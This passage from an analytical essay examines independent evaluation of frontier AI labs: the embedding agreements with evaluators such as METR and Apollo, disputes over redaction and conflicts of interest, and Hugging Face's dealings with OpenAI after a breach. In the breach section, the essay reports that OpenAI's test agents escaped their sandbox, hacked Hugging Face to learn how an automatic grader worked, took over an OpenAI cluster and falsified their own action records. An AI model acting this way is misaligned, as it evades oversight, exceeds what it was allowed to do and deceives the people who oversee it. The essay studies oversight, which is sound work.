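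Finally, the labs can offer evaluators jobs. Labs and evaluation groups hire from the same small group of people, and the labs have far more money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman points out that one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's November study of the company. The talks prove nothing about the study, which embarrassed Anthropic, but a reader would want to know about them.

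### Two pledges and a letter

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He reasoned that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. As a first step, he wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to this at once.

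Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. He called the evaluators permanent later in the essay, in a passage that The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed employee-like access the same day and promised that OpenAI would offer it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. A few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence", but added that the lab and the evaluator should agree on scope and access before testing. Much of the later disagreement was about what OpenAI would agree to.

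The evaluators published their own terms on 18 September, in the open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. It had five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. No frontier company should own or govern them, and they should have no other significant business with one.
2. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
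3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and the company should redact only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
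5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data could stay off limits.

Amodei and Altman had promised access but said little about what would happen when an evaluator found something embarrassing, and the letter dealt mostly with that. By October more than 200 people had signed it.

### Anthropic chooses Accenture

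On the same day as the letter, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that Faculty would test its models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

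Anthropic's choice of Accenture conflicted with the letter's first condition. The two companies had run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays for Faculty's work directly. It said it did so because the work was urgent, and that it wanted pooled or government funding in the long run, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

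Anthropic had some reason to choose a consulting firm. Accenture can hire more people than any nonprofit evaluator can, and it knows how businesses use the models. But Accenture would lose a lot if its findings drove customers away from Anthropic.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

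Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean leaking, and denied sharing any intellectual property.

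OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the researchers that being able to monitor models was important, and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

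Neither side published evidence that would let an outsider decide between them. Either way, the dismissals probably made the evaluators' work harder, because an embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to explain things and to mention problems it has not asked about. Staff now know that they can be fired for sharing too much with an evaluator, if OpenAI is right, or without having shared too much, if the researchers are right. The researchers warned in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that former colleagues already felt less free to speak, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

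Mowshowitz quotes Balesni's account of the week he left OpenAI, when he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and scope. Balesni asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access. He says nobody had a good answer.

### Negotiating the right to publish

On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the private talks to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of its talks.

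Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators who had already worked with it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The terms of the summer exercise had not allowed evaluators to disclose this independently.

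On 14 October METR published a proposal under which developers would allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced terms for METR that were close to these. Six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with METR much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk,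 except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after the review.

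Probation is a sensible way to learn whether an evaluator can keep secrets. But it also means that SecureBio and Anthropic are judging each other at the same time, and that Anthropic has the most control over an evaluator when the evaluator has the most to gain by pleasing it. Anthropic could reduce the problem by stating in advance what an evaluator has to do to move up, and by not considering the contents of the evaluator's reports when it decides.

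### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, linked the programme to the voluntary accord that the labs had signed at the White House.

Apollo has the most detailed terms. It has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and they will test four claims:

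- Training has not rewarded models for undermining their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model did reason its way towards it, the reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

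Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so OpenAI cannot block a fact in secret. This is a clever compromise, but an employee who wants to report something the company would rather not confirm has to go through the company first.

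The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought the Goodfire arrangement looked much like contract work.

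| | September pledges | Evaluators' letter | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI's four agreements, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, with private staff conversations | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed models and records, and staff whom OpenAI approves |
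| Duration | Ongoing | No period given | Part of the pledge of ongoing access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce, one training run for METR |
| Publication | No editorial control by the lab | Full editorial control for evaluators; brief, limited redaction | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may criticise | Apollo draws its own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact the evidence for them; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
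| Funding | Pooled or government money eventually, according to Anthropic | No pay that depends on findings, and funding that survives bad ones | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR takes no money from AI companies; OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations can read the messages OpenAI employees send each other on Slack. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams in many cases. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to talk to more employees and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

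Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. Mowshowitz noticed that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers this, which is their most important gap. An evaluator could do all the agreed work well without discovering that OpenAI had ignored its own safety framework.

### What the evaluators won

The evaluators got better terms in November than in the summer. Apollo can tell the public how redactions affect its conclusions, and it has months inside OpenAI, while the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days there. METR got even better terms from Anthropic, which could still have vetoed its reviews in May.

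Their letter probably deserves only some of the credit. Six days before it appeared, Amodei had already promised publication without editorial control, and more than two weeks afterwards the labs were still asking for strict control. METR had also spent a year reviewing Anthropic's reports and was difficult to replace. When OpenAI fell short, its critics mostly quoted Altman's pledge against him, since a company can dismiss outsiders' demands more easily than its own promise. The letter's clearest contribution was to list the details of a credible evaluation, such as who can talk to staff and what counts as a fair redaction, so journalists and employees knew what to look for.

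The letter was also a weak form of collective bargaining, because the signatories signed as individuals and did not promise to refuse worse terms. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, signed it, and two months later Transluce accepted six weeks of limited access. That may well have been the right decision, because six weeks of access can uncover problems. But it also showed OpenAI that it could offer less than the signatories had demanded and still get respected evaluators. Even if the nonprofits had all refused, a lab could have turned to a consulting firm, as Anthropic had already done.

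As a smaller commitment, evaluators could agree never to accept a contract that stops them from disclosing that a lab has redacted their report. An evaluator would lose little by refusing such a clause, and a lab would have trouble explaining in public why it needed one.

### The labs' case for secrecy

The labs' main worry is that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors, according to Reuters. An embedded evaluator sees how a lab trains its models and may work at a rival soon afterward. The labs have discussed assigning employees to watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Technology companies normally forbid the firms they hire from sharing confidential information. Anthropic and OpenAI are also heading for large share offerings, and a leak could be expensive.

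Anthropic also gives the usual reasons for not publishing everything, which are misuse and commercial sensitivity. It offers evaluators deep access instead, so that they can give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. It withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share that too, after an internal review, when there is a good enough reason. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team is separate even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

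These are good reasons for confidentiality agreements, separate teams and some redaction, but not for controlling what an evaluator concludes, because a finding such as "the monitoring is weak" reveals no trade secret. Some redactions are harder to judge. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an outsider needs to assess the risk. The dispute over Anthropic's redactions of METR's November study was of this kind.

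Banning evaluators from working inside two labs at once would protect secrets but make them more dependent on the lab they were evaluating, because they would have no other lab to work in if it disliked their report. Comparisons between labs, like METR's study of four in the spring, would also be harder. Separate teams within one evaluating organisation would protect most of the same secrets.

### Who counts as independent

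The Forum also has a written standard for its evaluators, AEF-1, which the letter's signatories gave as an example of suitable terms. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, and evaluators complete a checklist to show whether they met them. Two of the conditions are that the company supplying the AI system has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest. METR used AEF-1 for its Frontier Risk Report, and the signatories also cited early adoption by Transluce and SecureBio.

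In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the Forum's twelve member organisations are too close to the AI industry to call themselves independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and on 3 December he published a list of what he saw as loopholes in it.

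Bak-Coleman's simplest objection concerns employment. The checklist's question on this covers only staff who work for the lab or its direct competitors while evaluating it, so it misses people who left a lab last month, recently consulted for one or are waiting for a job offer. By comparison, the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. One contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently worked there, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of this in the report's checklist. In the November study of Anthropic, METR correctly answered "No" to the employment question while one evaluator was discussing a job with the company.

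Bak-Coleman is right about this, and the Forum could fix it by asking a few more questions. A ban on hiring former lab employees would be a mistake, because few other people know how frontier models are built, but readers should be able to see who those employees are. METR seems to accept the principle. Bak-Coleman's evidence about the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures, and its conflicts policy has staff consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

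Donors are a harder problem. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose whether their donors own stakes in AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also cast doubt on how independent METR is, pointing to its links with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. By its own account, METR accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this only partly meets the objection because it leaves out investors. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of the donors have moved their stakes into charities. He argues that the public may reasonably doubt an evaluator whose donors profit when a lab does well, even without evidence that any donor interfered. If evaluators published their main donors' holdings in AI companies, readers could at least judge for themselves.

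A lab can also own a stake in an evaluator that works with a competitor. AEF-1 requires the evaluator to disclose such a stake but does not expressly forbid the lab from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a fixed limit on such stakes would be better than relying on disclosure.

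Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is the most serious, because no disclosure form can resolve it. Every evaluator that hopes to be invited back has the same conflict of interest, so disclosing it doesn't help readers judge a particular report. The letter's ban on retaliation helps only if somebody can prove retaliation, and a lab can always give an innocent reason for choosing someone else next time. Somebody other than the lab would have to choose the evaluator to remove this conflict.

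### When the client stops choosing the auditor

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested that change on polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

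The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and much of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

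Since the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment alone would have achieved. Auditors may have become more honest mainly because somebody was checking their work. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can mislead a regulator on a large scale, and that different incentives can correct much of the problem. Nobody has found comparable misconduct among AI evaluators, whose published reports have often criticised the labs.

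Assigning evaluators to frontier AI labs at random would not work well, because there are only about five labs and perhaps a dozen serious evaluators. Any competent technician can measure smoke, but SecureBio and Goodfire cannot do each other's jobs. A lottery for a biological weapons assessment might have one or two entrants. Moving evaluators from lab to lab would also make the labs more afraid of leaks.

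Other parts of the Gujarat system would transfer more easily. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time they wrote. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, so the leading labs could afford a much larger fund. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate after working with one company for a set period. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both fund and accredit evaluators.

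Repeat measurements would be useful too. A second evaluator could redo a small part of the first one's work, chosen without warning, such as a sample of the transcripts it had read. This needs only two qualified organisations. It would help catch honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones, and honest mistakes are likely when evaluators have to rely on AI agents to read more material than people can.

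A lab could pay into a common fund and still turn away the evaluators the fund sends. The Gujarat plants, by contrast, could not refuse an audit, and their auditors reported to a regulator that could punish the plants. Anthropic accepts that evaluators' funding should eventually come from a source other than the lab they evaluate, but it still chooses its own evaluators, as does OpenAI.

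## Hugging Face's demands on OpenAI after the July 2026 breach

Evaluators learn most of what they know about a lab from the lab itself. Hugging Face was in a stronger position in July 2026 because OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers, so it had its own record of what they did and could publish it without asking anyone. Its dealings with OpenAI that summer are the clearest case so far of a smaller firm pressing a frontier lab to be open.

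### How the breach became public

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and instead of giving up they found ways to contact each other and reach the internet. METR, working with Redwood Research, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

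Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. The Indian Express reports that it alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed anything. On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public about the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a Hugging Face customer worried about its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI connected them to the break-in on 20 July and admitted responsibility the day after.

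| Date (2026) | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has broken into its servers |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that the agents were its own |
| 25 July | Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publishes two demands |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a 23-page technical account, and OpenAI adds seven points to its statement |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe at a security conference how the agents had communicated |
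| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood publish a 91-page one |

The early accounts left out a lot. In its admission, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. Five weeks later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it conceded that as early as late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. OpenAI now thought it should have acted sooner on some of these signs.

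According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted, what the affected datasets contained and which outside parties had played a role. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its own servers, but OpenAI held the records of their reasoning and most of their earlier actions.

### The two demands

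Others had asked for those records before Delangue did. On 24 July, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that others in the industry wanted a fuller explanation. The same day, Delangue posted that he was flying to San Francisco for "a little chat with that 'rogue agent'".

After meeting OpenAI, Hugging Face's CEO published his requests. He asked it to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they had done, so that any researcher could study them. He also asked it to commit $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences against such attacks, using "the best open and closed models", as quoted in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*.

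The request for computing grew out of a problem Hugging Face had during the break-in. Its staff had to feed the attackers' code to an AI model to work out what had happened, but the commercial models refused because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines and used it to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

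Whether OpenAI owed anything like $100 million depended partly on what had gone wrong. Delangue called the break-in the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, which would make it a problem for the whole industry. Some security researchers blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test properly. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026), on that view OpenAI owed an apology rather than a fund.

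According to the August reports, the agents escaped by using previously unknown flaws, which are hard to blame on a careless engineer. But OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning and had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later found that the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A company that could have stopped an attack with a tool it mostly had owes its victim more than an apology, though that doesn't establish whether $100 million is the right amount.

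### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI confirmed the meeting and promised a technical report within weeks. It kept that promise, although Delangue had asked for something else. The report and the accompanying post contain much that embarrassed the company, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

OpenAI gave the three people who carried out the METR and Redwood investigation about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The public received only excerpts. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty of them, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI's own post adds about twenty short quotations.

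Forlini described OpenAI's technical report as almost all text, with no code and no examples of the messages that staff had shown at the security conference, whereas Hugging Face's shorter report included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

Without the records, other researchers cannot test METR's conclusions. For example, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. It got that figure by having an AI model search the transcripts, and it knows the search missed some cases. Someone with the transcripts could run a better search, but nobody outside OpenAI can do so now.

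OpenAI had reasons to refuse. According to The Next Web, full traces would show competitors in detail how OpenAI's models behave with reduced safeguards. The traces would also contain working methods for breaking into real companies, along with passwords and private data. These are good reasons not to post everything online, but they don't justify denying a few dozen vetted researchers access to an edited set. OpenAI has not announced any such access.

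Delangue wanted the computing for developers who use Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI gave Hugging Face a place in its trusted access programme, through which security teams use its models for defensive work. This may have solved the problem of models refusing to help the victim of an attack, at least for Hugging Face's own staff, but it did nothing for those developers. And OpenAI had announced it on 21 July, four days before Delangue published his demands, so it was hardly a response to them.

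By early December 2026 OpenAI had made no public commitment to release the traces or supply the $100 million of computing. Hugging Face may soon need the computing less, because in September Nvidia revealed plans to buy the company for $12.9 billion. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* reports that the deal should close in the first half of 2027, although the US Department of Justice is investigating its effect on competition.

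### The investigation on OpenAI's terms

The METR and Redwood investigation was the closest thing to the independent study that Delangue wanted. METR had published a proposal for such investigations in late July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and allow deeper inquiry into the most serious. On 29 July it agreed terms with OpenAI for the first such investigation.

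The agreement listed seven questions, covering matters such as which models had taken part, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they did. Six were close to questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. Three of METR's own topics were missing:

- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents
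- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it

The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for putting things right.

OpenAI also chose the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It ended the period there because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which makes sense if the subject is Hugging Face. But from 13 to 19 July the agents turned to OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Those six days are the most relevant to whether a lab can lose control of its own systems, but METR could not examine them or the agents' use of message boards in training since May.

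Within these limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit to its premises. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their first two drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they got a much fuller set, which METR checked and found to cover the vast majority of the relevant activity. They also spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers.

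METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR found that its analysis often favored the agents it was reading about. In one case an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis. A second check with another company's model would have been sensible, though OpenAI might not have wanted its records to go to a competitor.

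OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It also commented on the drafts, and METR changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The two sides tried to agree on wording to show readers where something was redacted. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. One noted redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model. Other labs would probably want that information most, since it might help them judge whether their own models could do the same.

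METR disclosed in a footnote that its worry about deterring labs from inviting outsiders in "impacted judgment calls" as it drafted, edited and redacted the report.

Critics see OpenAI's control over the review as its central weakness. Arnold and Llerena, two commentators quoted by Common Dreams, objected that the only known examiners of the incident had worked "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body with legal powers to take over such work. Sceptics can add that OpenAI can present the review as independent even though it set the questions and dates, supplied the data and the analysis tool, and could remove what it liked.

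In its defence, METR says that it stands by its substantive claims despite these pressures, and that OpenAI was very forthcoming and shared more data when asked. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, called the exercise "an excellent precedent" in a summary he published the next day. If a lab is treated fairly after its first serious incident, it may well invite investigators in after the next one.

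The contents of the report favour METR. In July OpenAI had said the attack was an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, well before they attacked Hugging Face. They wrongly believed that an automatic marker would reject answers obtained by cheating, and they broke in mainly to learn how the marker worked. OpenAI's post, published the same day as METR's report, still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, although it later acknowledged that most agents already had the right answer. METR also described how the agents had tampered with records of their own actions, a finding that would embarrass any lab.

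The pressure does not seem to have suppressed the main findings. It may have affected emphasis and tone, which readers cannot check, though METR's footnote at least warns them about it. The restrictions on scope did more damage, because even a candid report could not have answered a question that the agreement excluded.

### What gave Hugging Face its leverage

By 20 July, the chance of exposure and the damage from being caught hiding something, p and D in the disclosure inequality, were both very high for OpenAI. Hugging Face had logs of thousands of actions, had already told the public about the attack, and had signed no agreement limiting what it could reveal. The FBI knew about the attack, and security experts wanted to know who was behind it. To stay silent, OpenAI would have had to gamble that nobody would trace the agents. It admitted responsibility within a day of making the connection.

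OpenAI might have done the same without this pressure, but another episode gives some reason for doubt. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's editing history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

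The cases differ in seriousness, and OpenAI may have thought that posts on an abandoned wiki did not deserve an announcement. But the wiki also had no security team and no chief executive with a large following. OpenAI then promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. The framework could help other small firms more than the traces, since few of them could detect and document an attack as Hugging Face did.

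Hugging Face lost most of its leverage once OpenAI confessed. It could not threaten to reveal the traces because it did not have them. Releasing them would have exposed OpenAI's secrets, and paying $100 million would have set a price for a type of accident that is likely to happen again. By refusing, OpenAI risked only some further criticism. When Delangue made his demands, no regulator had ordered OpenAI to disclose anything, and he had not sued. A lawsuit might have let Hugging Face ask a court for the records, but it would have been slow and would have ended friendly cooperation.

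Hugging Face chose to be friendly from the start. OpenAI's statement of 21 July quoted Delangue thanking it for its collaboration. That was reasonable, since Hugging Face was in the middle of an emergency and needed OpenAI's help to learn what had happened. But Delangue offered this goodwill before asking for anything in return. He might have got further by making his praise depend on a smaller request, such as the records of what the agents had done on Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face had already logged much of that, so OpenAI would have found it harder to justify keeping the records secret.

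Hugging Face did better by publishing its own evidence. Its technical account came out four weeks before OpenAI's, when Fortune (2026) described pressure on OpenAI from security researchers, executives and most of the AI industry. Journalists could then compare the two accounts and see what OpenAI's left out.

The breach also helped the case against restricting open models, which anyone can download and on which Hugging Face's business depends. The US government was under pressure to restrict them. On 27 July Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of dozens of companies, including Hugging Face as a founding member, that would develop open tools for cyber defence. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many of the same firms had just signed a letter urging the government not to ban open models. OpenAI later signed it too. The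 Next Web judged that an American company's need for a Chinese model to clean up after an American one had done more to shift the debate in Washington than any lobbying document.

Hugging Face won more support for open models than it won concessions from OpenAI. Its interest in open models made its demands easier to dismiss as part of a campaign, though it doesn't make the demand for traces any less reasonable.

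### Anthropic's incidents the same summer

Anthropic reported three incidents of unauthorised access of its own on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real-world systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Within weeks, three of the five frontier labs had admitted to such incidents.

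Disclosing an incident is much less damaging for a lab when another lab has already done so. OpenAI's disclosure had already caused most of the shock, and readers could see that the problem was not limited to one company. Silence had also become riskier, because every organisation with unexplained activity on its servers that spring now had a reason to ask the labs about it. In Grossman's account of unravelling, the seller with the best product discloses first. Here, OpenAI disclosed first, after its victim had already gone public, and its rivals followed.

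Pressure probably doesn't explain all of Anthropic's behaviour. METR noted in its July proposal that Anthropic had already reported agents escaping from their test environments to cheat on tasks. Anthropic also announced its plan for a METR review when it disclosed the incidents, whereas OpenAI announced its own review eight days after its admission. By then, security researchers and executives were already demanding more.

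Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote after METR's report that the right response was to "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". By the start of September, Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its training (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had also paused some training and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. Hugging Face had not asked either company to pause, and neither was required to.

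## Business customers, insurers and investors

Hugging Face could press OpenAI because it had a record of OpenAI's agents breaking into its servers. Most firms that depend on a frontier lab have no such record, but they have leverage as current or prospective customers because the lab wants their money. Insurers and shareholders, who also deal with the labs over money, usually expect answers before they commit any.

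### What a buyer can ask for

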